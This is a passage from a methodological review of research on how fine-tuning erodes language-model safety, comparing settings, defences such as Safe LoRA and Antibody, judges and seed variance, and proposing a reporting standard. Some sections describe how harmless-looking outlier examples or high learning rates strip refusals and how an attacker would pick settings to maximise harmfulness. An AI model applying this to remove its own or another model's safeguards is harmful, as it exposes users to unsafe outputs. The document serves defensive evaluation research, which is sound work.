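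The choice of data could matter even more than the settings. Llama-2 gave no unsafe answers after training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, and only 0.19% of its answers were unsafe after training on 50,000. Kim and colleagues found that ORCA resembled safety data more closely than Dolly and Alpaca did, but the similarity was still so low that they doubt it fully explains the result.

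### How much the scores show

The list of refusal phrases is crude. It includes "illegal", "unethical", "OpenAI" and "Hello!", so an answer that uses the word "illegal" and then gives full instructions counts as safe. The opposite error is possible too. In one sample answer, a model tells the user that they can't spread fake news and should check their facts. This is harmless but contains none of the listed phrases, so it would count as unsafe.

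On Dolly, the best-tuned run was also safer than the default run by GPT-4o score, but the improvement was smaller than by keyword. A perfectly safe model would score 1. The default run scored 1.594 and the best-tuned run 1.338, so the excess over 1 fell by 43%, while the number of unsafe answers by keyword fell by 71%. On Alpaca, the reductions were 46% by GPT-4o score and 56% by keyword.

Kim and colleagues also tested the models trained on Dolly with harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks. The safer settings lowered the score on these prompts from 80.5% to 74.8% for Llama-2 and from 88.6% to 80.0% for Qwen2.5. Some of the added safety may therefore be general caution.

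A more serious problem is that MT-Bench doesn't show whether a model has learned anything from Dolly. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 5.40 on MT-Bench before fine-tuning, 3.92 after training on Alpaca and 3.36 after training on Dolly. These scores aren't strictly comparable with the other team's, because the two teams may have used different versions of the judge. But if fine-tuning on these datasets lowers MT-Bench scores, a run that barely changed the model would look good on both safety and usefulness. The loss on held-out Dolly examples would better show whether the gentle runs learned as much as the default one.

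### A moving average of the weights

Finding good settings takes many trial runs, so Kim and colleagues also propose a method that works with fixed ones. At every step, it updates a running average of the weights:

θ_avg,t = η · θ_avg,t−1 + (1 − η) · θ_t

where θ_t is the current set of weights and η is the share kept from the previous average. The aim is to preserve what the original model knew about safety. At η = 0.25, this gave the 2.70% on Dolly in the table. Llama-2 gave 10.2% unsafe answers at η = 0.01 and none at 0.4, but at 0.4 its MT-Bench score fell to 3.29.

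It's hard to see why the formula would reduce unsafe answers from 16% to under 3%. The original weights' share of the average shrinks by a factor of η at each step, so at η = 0.25 it is below one in a million after ten steps. If the program only records the average while training continues separately, the average is nearly identical to the latest weights. If training instead continues from the average, each change is multiplied by 1 − η, which is equivalent to lowering the learning rate by 25%. Neither seems enough to explain the drop. The program may do something the formula leaves out, such as repeatedly pulling the weights back towards the original model.

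The moving average compares well with older methods for preventing forgetting. Penalising the size of weight changes left unsafe answers at 14.4% on Dolly and 18.5% on Alpaca, about the same as with no protection. Blocking any update that would raise the loss on stored safety examples gave the lowest rates, 0.6% and 2.3%, but this method requires safety data and scored lower on MT-Bench than the moving average.

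### Sweeps on the riskiest harmless data

Dolly and Alpaca contain a few examples that damage a model's safety far more than the rest. Guan and colleagues looked for them by picking harmless examples with unusually large gradients, adjusted for answer length. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 of these for five epochs at a learning rate of 5e-5, which takes only 25 updates at their batch size of 20. On a scale from 1 to 5, harmfulness rose from 1.18 to 3.71 with the selected Dolly examples, compared with 1.21 for 100 random Dolly examples and 3.55 for openly harmful data.

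When they varied the learning rate, harmfulness increased with the rate and levelled off above 5e-5. They suggest a lower rate could be a simple and effective protection. A defence tested only on this plateau would seem unaffected by the learning rate, much as Antidote seemed unaffected by extra epochs.

Batch size had a less regular effect. Of the sizes tried, from 2 to 40, those between 10 and 20 did the most harm, whereas Kim and colleagues had found larger batches safer. With training fixed at five epochs, larger batches also mean fewer updates, from 250 at a batch size of 2 to about 15 at 40. But the number of updates can't fully explain the result, because 250 updates did less harm than 25 or 50. When Guan and colleagues mixed the risky examples into a larger set of ordinary ones, so that they made up 1% of the total, smaller batches did more harm, which agrees with Kim and colleagues'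 finding.

Wang and colleagues also varied the learning rate on risky data. When they trained Qwen3-8B on the 1,000 Dolly examples they ranked as most dangerous, its harmfulness rate was 71% at a learning rate of 5e-5 and 13.9% at 1e-5. Groups of examples with higher risk scores did more damage at every learning rate they tried, though lowering the learning rate shrank the differences between groups.

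A low learning rate doesn't guarantee that a model stays safe, however. In the longer experiment on 5,000 Dolly examples, the same model lost most of its safety at a learning rate of 5e-6. That run lasted about 6,250 steps, compared with 1,250 for the run at 1e-5. If both runs used the same schedule, the learning rate summed over all steps was two and a half times as large in the longer run. A provider that limits the learning rate but not the number of steps could therefore still produce unsafe models.

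Gentle settings also preserve whatever state the model is in when training starts. Guan and colleagues took a model that their selected examples had already made less safe and trained it for one epoch on 2,000 clinical questions. Its final harmfulness was 3.39 at a learning rate of 5e-6 and 2.78 at 2e-5, so the higher rate left it safer. A model that hadn't been trained on those examples scored 1.31 after the same clinical training. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model can't rely on a low learning rate to keep it safe, because it may already be unsafe.

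### The control a gentle test needs

A defence tested at gentle settings has to beat an undefended model trained at the same settings. With the best settings Kim and colleagues found, Llama-2 fine-tuned on Dolly gives 4.6% unsafe answers without any defence, compared with 16% at the default settings. If a developer added a new defence at the best settings and also got 4.6%, the defence would have had no effect, but comparing that result with the default run would wrongly credit the defence with the improvement.

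The moving average passes this test on Alpaca and possibly on Dolly. On Alpaca it had 16 unsafe answers out of 520, compared with 42 for the best ordinary run, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. On Dolly the counts were 14 and 24, a difference that could be sampling noise. Both results would have looked equally convincing if the moving average had been compared only with the default runs.

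Gentle settings can also leave a defence little room to improve safety. If the undefended model gives unsafe answers to 2% of requests, even a perfect defence can lower that rate by only two percentage points, and a test with 520 requests can't measure such a small gain well. Developers therefore need at least one harsher setting at which the undefended model becomes clearly unsafe. Hsu and colleagues used one when they raised Llama-3's learning rate to test Safe LoRA on harmful data.

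A company with harmless data also needs to compare a defense with undefended runs that reach the same accuracy at lower learning rates. Li, Yao and colleagues compared their frozen Llama-3 only with undefended training at 1e-4. An undefended run at 1e-5 might have learned the task equally well and been just as safe, in which case a company could skip the freeze.

### Whether more epochs help or hurt

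Researchers disagree about the effect of longer training on harmless data. According to Kim and colleagues, Qi, Zeng and colleagues had found that the number of epochs matters little. Kim and colleagues agree for high learning rates such as 5e-5, where the damage to safety comes early and persists. But at a lower rate, extra epochs reduced Llama-2's unsafe answers from 15.6% to 8.6%, while its MT-Bench score stayed about the same or improved.

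Vishnubhotla and colleagues have the broadest evidence on this point. They fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets with LoRA, using two ranks and two choices of which layers to adapt. Each of the 80 runs lasted five epochs, with a peak learning rate of 2e-4. They measured harmfulness by having Llama Guard 3 score the models' answers to 1,840 questions from four sources.

Safety generally got worse in the first two epochs and then improved, so stopping after one epoch to protect the model might have left it less safe. By the fifth epoch, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B were about as safe as before fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B, which started with a harmfulness rate of 27%, often became safer than it had been. Only Llama-3.2-1B ended up more harmful on average. Task accuracy kept rising during training and was usually highest at the last checkpoint, so a company that chose a checkpoint by accuracy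 would often have got one of the safer ones.

Wang and colleagues saw the opposite, with safety declining over ten epochs. In one closely matched case, both teams trained Llama-3.1-8B on part of Alpaca with LoRA, but one used a peak learning rate of 2e-4 and the other 5e-6.

At a batch size of 16, the five-epoch run on Alpaca takes about 3,980 steps, and its learning rates sum to about 0.40, including roughly 0.13 in the first epoch. The sum for the ten-epoch run is at most 0.031. Even allowing for differences in their LoRA settings, the ten-epoch run probably involved less training than the first epoch of the five-epoch run. Wang and colleagues may therefore have recorded only the initial decline, and their model might have recovered with much more training, but neither team tested this.

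The schedule could also have contributed to the recovery. Vishnubhotla and colleagues lowered the learning rate linearly after a short warmup, so the first two epochs account for about 62% of the summed learning rate and the last for 4%. Safety recovered while the updates were shrinking. Separate runs planned for one, two and five epochs would show whether the extra data or the falling rate was responsible.

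Part of the recovery may come from how safety was measured. A second judge, which checks whether an answer complies with the request, also scored the models trained on Alpaca. For Llama-3.2-1B, the compliance rate rose overall between the first and fifth epochs, while Llama Guard rated fewer answers harmful. Researchers using different judges could draw opposite conclusions about how extra epochs affect the same model's safety.

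Whether fine-tuning appears harmless also depends on the test questions. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was clearly safer than the original model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

The meaningless answers that Llama Guard misclassified came mainly from models trained on ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions). These answers probably account for much of the 48.7% harmfulness rate of the most accurate Qwen3-4B model trained on ARC. For Qwen3-4B, harmfulness rose with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to another language model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity next to safety scores, which would help readers spot broken models.

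### Safe LoRA on harmless tasks

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also applied Safe LoRA to their trained adapters. Safe LoRA projects a finished update onto the alignment directions. For each model and task, they picked the plain LoRA copy with the highest accuracy and two Safe LoRA copies, one for accuracy and one for low harmfulness. The table gives some of the results, with task accuracy followed by the harmfulness rate, both in per cent.

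| Model and task | Plain LoRA | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 67.7 / 3.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 72.8 / 8.5 | 79.1 / 6.9 | 78.1 / 6.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 86.9 / 48.7 | 85.9 / 5.8 | 84.8 / 4.5 |

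For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the most accurate Safe LoRA copy halved harmfulness with almost no loss of accuracy. The safest copy was only slightly less harmful, and it lost most of the accuracy that training had added to the original 45.9%. On the science questions, the most accurate Safe LoRA copies of both 8-billion-parameter models were less accurate and more harmful than plain LoRA. Across all 16 combinations of model and task, the most accurate Safe LoRA copy was less harmful than plain LoRA in 11 and more harmful in five, though two of these differences were negligible.

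In most of these cases there was little damage to prevent. Llama-3.1-8B had a harmfulness rate of 5.1% before fine-tuning and 6.9% after plain LoRA on GSM8K. With 1,840 test questions, sampling alone could produce a difference of that size. The largest apparent success, on ARC, came mostly from Safe LoRA keeping the model answering in sentences.

The comparison also favours Safe LoRA because it includes the safest of 20 Safe LoRA copies, from four LoRA configurations and five epochs, but not the safest plain LoRA copy. Plain LoRA's harmfulness also varied from epoch to epoch, so choosing its safest copy would have improved its results too.

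Qwen3-4B's higher GSM8K accuracy with Safe LoRA suggests that plain fine-tuning had changed the weights too much. Safe LoRA's projection removes part of an update, so it can help when the update is too large. A lower learning rate might have had the same benefit, but all the runs used 2e-4.

### When safe answers make a model less safe

Good settings may not be enough if the training data weakens refusals. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make three models safer by training them on a more cautious model's answers to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. The more cautious model was OpenAI's o1-mini. They trained with LoRA for two epochs at a learning rate of 2e-4, the settings that had performed best in their comparison.

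The share of unsafe answers on a separate multilingual test rose for all three models, from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B, and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama-3-8B. With repeated runs, the increases were statistically significant for Gemma and Qwen but not for Llama. The training also did some general damage, lowering the models' scores on GSM8K, a maths test, by between 5 and 8 points.

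Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to answers that discuss a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing. Another model classified about a third of o1-mini's answers this way. When the researchers removed these answers from the training data, two of the three models became safer than they were before fine-tuning, although their maths scores still fell.

This result contradicts Kim and colleagues less directly than it may seem to. Dolly and Alpaca mostly cover everyday subjects, whereas every prompt here came from a safety test, and the models had to respond in several languages. The students' learning rate was also ten times Kim and colleagues' default, though LoRA and full fine-tuning rates aren't directly comparable. A company whose data covers medicine, crime or self-harm may be closer to this case than to Dolly, and would need to test its own data at several learning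 rates before relying on gentle settings.

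## A survey of what papers report and how it affects comparisons

Anyone choosing between published defences has to compare results from different training runs. The table below shows the settings behind eight defences from 2024 to 2026. The newest is the chance-constrained method in *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026). At every training step, it checks how well the model still predicts a set of safe answers and corrects the update if too many of those answers have become noticeably less likely.

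The entries describe each paper's main experiments. A setting counts as varied only if the researchers changed it while keeping the model and task the same.

| Defence | Learning rate | Epochs | Examples | Rate varied | Length varied | Task score and undefended control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | 5e-5 (Llama-2), 1e-3 (Llama-3) | 5 | 100 to about 50,000 | No | No | Control throughout, task score for summaries |
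| RepNoise | 3e-5 to 8e-5 | 1 | 1,000 or 10,000 | Yes | Only by number of examples | Control throughout, no ordinary task in the data |
| Antidote | 1e-7 to 1e-3 | 1 to 40 | 5,000 | Yes | Yes | Both throughout |
| SPPFT | 1e-4 to 6e-4, or 1e-5 with harmful data | 3 | 1,000 to 4,000 | No | No | Control throughout, no task score with harmful data |
| SaLoRA | 2e-4 | 1 | About 50,000 | No | No | Control throughout, accuracy for commonsense questions |
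| Antibody | 1e-5 by default | 20 by default, 10 to 100 in a sweep | 1,000 | Yes | Yes | Both at the default, harmful score only in the sweeps |
| SBR | 1e-5 | 20, and up to 50 | 1,000 | No | Yes | Both at 20 epochs |
| Chance constraint | 1e-5 | 20 | 1,000 | No | No | Both, at every harmful share |

Only the Antidote paper gives task accuracy and an undefended control at every setting of both the learning-rate and epoch sweeps. Nguyen and colleagues plot harmful scores for Antibody and Booster over a range of learning rates and epochs, but leave out accuracy and the undefended model. Their plots show Booster's harmful score rising in longer runs, but don't show whether the model was also learning more maths.

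The learning rates aren't directly comparable either. SPPFT trains all the weights outside its frozen layers, while Safe LoRA, SaLoRA, Antidote, Antibody and the chance-constrained method were tested with LoRA. Even between LoRA runs, the adapter's scaling factor can differ a lot. Under the usual convention, it is 4/32, or 0.125, in the chance-constrained experiments, about eight times Antidote's.

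### Three kinds of omission

Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe earlier work on fine-tuning and safety as either under-specified or limited in the settings it covers. A third problem is that a paper can test a setting where its defence fails but report the failure only in an appendix.

Nobody can repeat a run exactly if the paper leaves out a setting. All eight papers state a learning rate and a number of epochs for their main experiments, so the omissions are mostly smaller details. For example, Entesari and Fazlyab compare their method with a faster variant without saying how many random seeds they used. In that comparison, their method solved 14.0% of GSM8K problems, compared with an average of 26.7% over three seeds in the main results and 17.0% for the aligned model before fine-tuning. The 14.0% might come from one unlucky seed, but readers can't check.

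Papers much more often state a setting but never vary it. Five of the eight papers used a single learning rate for each combination of model and data: those on Safe LoRA, SPPFT, SaLoRA, SBR and the chance-constrained method. All but the SBR paper also kept the training length fixed. Other researchers can repeat these runs, but the results don't show whether the defence would still work at twice the learning rate.

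Results from a single fixed setting are harder to interpret when the paper also omits the task score. Li, Yao and colleagues used a learning rate of 1e-5, far below the rates in their other tests, when they mixed harmful examples into the data. Their table for these mixtures gives harmfulness but no score for the ordinary task. Some of the models may have learned little at that rate, with or without frozen layers.

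RepNoise is the one clear case of a failure reported only in an appendix, which shows that the defence breaks at a higher learning rate or in a second epoch. By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues say in their main text that Antibody's harmful score rises once the learning rate reaches 1e-4.

Entesari and Fazlyab's abstract says that the chance-constrained method consistently outperforms existing baselines, but the main results leave out Antibody. The appendix compares the two methods on three models and three tasks, with half the training data harmful. Antibody had a lower harmful score in eight of the nine combinations, and it was also more accurate in five of those eight. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, Antibody had a harmful score of 72.1% and an accuracy of 33.3%, compared with 79.4% and 26.8% for the chance-constrained method.

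They report Antibody separately because it replaces the alignment training as well as the fine-tuning, and its alignment lasts 20 epochs instead of three, so its models start out safer. On GSM8K, fine-tuning raised the harmful score of Qwen-3.5-4B by 31.5 points with Antibody but by only one point with the chance-constrained method. The separate table is reasonable, but the claim in the abstract is too broad.

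None of this shows that anyone chose settings to hide a weakness. Conference papers have page limits, and each sweep uses computing time that researchers could spend on another model or task. Eight papers are also too few to show how common these practices are in the field.

### How a default spreads

Three teams working on different defences in 2026 used a learning rate of 1e-5, 20 epochs and 1,000 examples. Nguyen and colleagues say their training setup follows earlier work. Entesari and Fazlyab used the same three values for their own method and seven rivals. They explain that training for 20 epochs exposes every defence to harmful data for long enough that none looks good only because the model was under-trained, but they give no comparable reason for the learning rate.

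A shared default saves teams from searching for a setting and stops them from picking a convenient one for every new method. But it can also make experiments look more alike than they are. The next table shows harmful scores from the three teams after training on film reviews mixed with harmful examples.

| Team | Harmful share | Optimizer steps | No defence | Vaccine | Lisa | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
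| Nguyen and colleagues | 20% | About 1,260 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 22.9 | 14.3 |
| Lu and colleagues | 10% | About 630 | 67.8 | 61.4 | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | 25% | 2,000 | 51.6 | 66.5 | 44.7 | 60.0 |

Booster was 22 points safer than no defence in the first test and 8 points safer in the second, but 8 points more harmful in the third. All three tests ran for 20 epochs, but the number of steps ranged from 630 to 2,000 because the batch sizes were 16, 32 and 10. The number of steps can't fully explain the results, since Booster did best in the test with the middle number of steps. The tests also used different models and shares of harmful data.

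Another problem with the undefended control in the third test is that Entesari and Fazlyab aligned it for three epochs but aligned the Booster and Vaccine models for 20, following the original recipes. They don't report how harmful those two models were before fine-tuning, so Booster's score of 60.0 could reflect damage from fine-tuning, a worse starting point or both. They make nearly the same point about Antibody but keep Booster and Vaccine in the main table.

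Copying a rival method's own settings can also make a comparison unfair. Entesari and Fazlyab ran Safe LoRA with a similarity threshold of 0.5, which seems to have removed nearly everything that fine-tuning had taught Qwen-3.5-4B. When half the data was harmful, GSM8K accuracy was 13.5%, compared with 17.0% before fine-tuning and 63.3% after fine-tuning with no defence. A lower threshold might have preserved more of the model's gains in maths. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, Lee and colleagues found that the same threshold restored almost no refusals. Entesari and Fazlyab's version of SaLoRA may also differ from the original. They describe it as removing a safety direction from each gradient, whereas the original method places a fixed matrix after the adapter.

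They tuned their own method on film reviews with Qwen-3.5-4B, one of the nine combinations in their main results. This probably gave the method only a small advantage, because the harmful score stayed between 30% and 35% for every value they tried.

A higher learning rate would test the chance-constrained method more directly. Let g be the amount by which the model violates the safety constraint, and d the direction of the next update. The method requires

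∇g · d ≤ −κg

where κ sets how quickly it must correct a violation. A step of size η in direction d changes g by about η∇g · d, which is at most −ηκg. Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to 1/η, so a single step should cancel the whole violation. But this calculation leaves out an error that grows with η², and it assumes plain gradient steps, whereas the experiments used AdamW. The method might still work at 3e-5 or 1e-4, but the results at 1e-5 can't settle that.

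The paper's parameter values also simplify the constraint. The method gives each safe answer a penalty of max(1 + β(Δ − τ), 0), where Δ is the increase in the model's loss on that answer, and requires the average penalty to be at most α. With β = 10 and τ = 0.1, the penalty is max(10Δ, 0), so the method controls an average after all. With α = 0.05, the average increase can be at most 0.005, counting answers whose loss fell as zero, so they can't offset increases on others.

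### How much scores change between runs

Two runs with identical settings can give quite different safety scores. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 examples each from Dolly and Alpaca, using LoRA with a learning rate of 2e-5 and a batch size of 64. They ran each setup with five random seeds and saved the model after each of five epochs.

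Each copy answered 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a test covering 44 kinds of harm, and a judge model counted how many requests the copy fulfilled. In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. A researcher who trained one model with a new defence and one without could see a gap of about nine percentage points even if the defence had no effect.

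Randomness in how a model chooses words adds more variation. At temperature 0, a model always picks its most likely next word, while higher temperatures make the choice more random. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased average harmfulness for the Llama models but had no clear effect on Mistral. The ranges for the Llama models overlapped so much that a researcher with one run at each temperature could have concluded the opposite. When Fraser and colleagues gave one fine-tuned Llama model the same racist request twice, it criticised the user once and complied the other time.

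A judge that checks only for compliance can also miss large differences between answers. When asked for insults to use against a relative, the Llama model produced a harmless remark about the economy, while the Mistral model produced a list of abuse. The judge counted both as fulfilled requests, but a toxicity classifier scored the first 0.04 and the second 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Fraser and colleagues also tested how the content of the data matters, apart from the process of fine-tuning. They kept the Dolly and Alpaca questions but replaced the answers with ones that Llama-3.2-1B had written itself. Training on these did much less damage than training on the original answers with the same settings. A comparison between two defences can therefore be misleading if the teams use the same settings but different data.

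An earlier study found that harmfulness rose or stayed high as training continued. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, a group that includes three of the same researchers, later found that safety often recovered after the second epoch. The difference in training budgets may explain these results, as it may for Wang and colleagues' runs. The first study trained for about 1,145 steps at a learning rate of 2e-5, so its learning rates summed over all steps come to at most 0.023, compared with about 0.40 for the later five-epoch runs on Alpaca.

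### Choosing settings by task accuracy

The proposal by Vishnubhotla and colleagues to choose settings by task accuracy can be written as a rule. Let A(s) be task accuracy on held-out examples at setting s, and H(s) the harmfulness rate. The rule is to find

s* = the setting with the highest A(s)

and to report H(s*). Each method gets its own s*, which is easier to justify than a setting copied from an earlier paper. The rule also puts different methods on a common footing. Safe LoRA and SaLoRA, for instance, were tested with different learning rates, epochs, ranks, trained layers, harmful questions and judges, so their published scores can't be compared directly.

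The proposal needs a task whose answers a program can check. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that Alpaca, which many safety papers use, has no standard accuracy measure. They carried out only part of the search themselves, because they kept the learning rate at the value recommended in the documentation for Unsloth, a training library. A different learning rate might have given better accuracy and perhaps changed the harmfulness rate.

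On easy tasks, accuracy may not identify a single best setting. In the chance-constrained experiments with Qwen-3.5-4B on film reviews, all methods reached 94% to 98% accuracy when half the data was harmful, but their harmful scores ranged from 34% to 69%. With only 200 test reviews, many of the accuracy differences could be noise. A customer could treat all settings within the margin of error as equally accurate and choose the safest.

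On harder tasks, a customer might accept slightly lower accuracy for more safety. The next table gives results for the same model on GSM8K with 5% harmful data. SafeGrad, a rival method, adjusts the task gradient when it conflicts with a gradient that preserves safe answers.

| Method | Accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| Before alignment and fine-tuning | 28.0% | 43.0% |
| Aligned, before fine-tuning | 17.0% | 35.0% |
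| No defence | 66.5% | 47.0% |
| SafeGrad | 62.3% | 41.5% |
| Chance constraint | 39.5% | 38.6% |
| AsFT | 15.3% | 36.7% |

Someone choosing by accuracy alone would pick the undefended model from the table. SafeGrad is about 4 points less accurate, but its harmful score is 5.5 points lower, which many customers might prefer. At this share of harmful data, SafeGrad was nearly as safe as Entesari and Fazlyab's method and solved far more problems, although they say that only their method kept harmfulness low while improving accuracy. Their claim is stronger when half the data is harmful, because SafeGrad's harmful score then rises to 49.5%, compared with 36.0% for their method.

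The table also has no undefended run with an accuracy of about 40%. A lower learning rate or an earlier stop might have produced one, and that run could have been as safe as the chance-constrained model. As with the Antidote results, a fair comparison needs undefended runs at several settings, even if the defence is tested at only one.

Accuracy is the wrong criterion for an attacker who wants only a model that answers harmful requests. Even an attacker who mixes in maths problems to avoid detection doesn't care how many the model solves. The attacker wants

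the highest H(s) among settings where C(s) ≥ c

where C is general capability and c is the lowest level at which the model is still useful. TamperBench uses a rule of this kind to choose its strongest attacks.

The two rules can give very different results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defended model reaches 82% accuracy and 15% harmfulness at a learning rate of 3e-5, and 78% accuracy and 75% harmfulness at 1e-4. A paper following the first rule would use 3e-5 and report 15% harmfulness. An attacker would use 1e-4 and get 75%, provided the model is still capable enough. The 15% figure is useful to an honest customer, but a developer releasing open weights needs the 75% figure. A fine-tuning provider needs both, because its customers may include attackers who can choose any setting it allows.

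### What a paper should report

A short reporting standard could prevent most of the problems in these comparisons.

1. Give the peak learning rate, schedule, warmup, batch size, optimizer steps and number of examples, along with the LoRA rank and scaling constant. The same 20 epochs can mean 630 steps or 2,000.
2. Test several learning rates and training lengths together, from settings where the model barely learns to settings where it starts to lose general ability. A defence that survives one epoch at a high rate may fail in the second.
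3. Report task accuracy beside every harmfulness score, or general capability if all the data is harmful. Otherwise a model that learned nothing can look well defended.
4. Run an undefended model at every setting, after the same amount of alignment training, and report its harmfulness before fine-tuning. A weak starting point can otherwise look like damage from fine-tuning.
5. Use at least three seeds and show each result. The average matters to ordinary customers, while an attacker can keep the most harmful model.
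6. Give rival methods as many tuning trials as the new one, or say that they had fewer. Settings copied from another paper may not suit a new model or task.
7. Name the judge, the test questions and the temperature, and check that the answers make sense. A judge may mark meaningless text as harmful.
8. State in the main text the mildest tested setting at which the defence fails. Many readers never reach the appendix.

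A modest grid of four learning rates, three training lengths and three seeds takes 36 runs per method, or 72 for one method and an undefended model. Entesari and Fazlyab trained or repaired 81 models (nine methods, three shares and three seeds) just to test three more shares of harmful data on one task. Researchers with a similar budget could run the grid if they gave up one of their other sweeps.

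The computing time is also manageable for a small model. With runs of 500, 2,000 and 8,000 steps, each method needs 126,000 steps in total. Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-4B on film reviews with one A100 GPU, and measured 0.137 seconds per step for plain fine-tuning and 0.282 seconds for their method. At those speeds, both grids together would take about 15 hours. However, their figures for examples per second imply about four examples per step, not the stated ten. If so, the grids would take about 37 hours with ten examples per step. Larger models and longer texts would take more time, and researchers would also have to generate and judge answers from 72 models.

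Commercial services cost more. Fraser and colleagues paid $37.95 for one five-epoch run on Dolly with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so 36 runs of that size would cost about $1,370.

Saving copies of the model during a long run can reduce the number of training steps needed, but only if the learning rate stays constant after warmup. Under a cosine schedule, each training length needs its own run. With a constant rate, 12 runs per method, each 8,000 steps long, can produce all 36 models and cut the total from 126,000 steps to 96,000.

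Three seeds still leave much uncertainty. If harmful scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, two averages of three runs must differ by about 9 points to be significantly different at the 95% level in a standard test. Researchers who can't run more seeds for every setting could run each of the 12 settings once, then add repeats around the point where the defence begins to fail.
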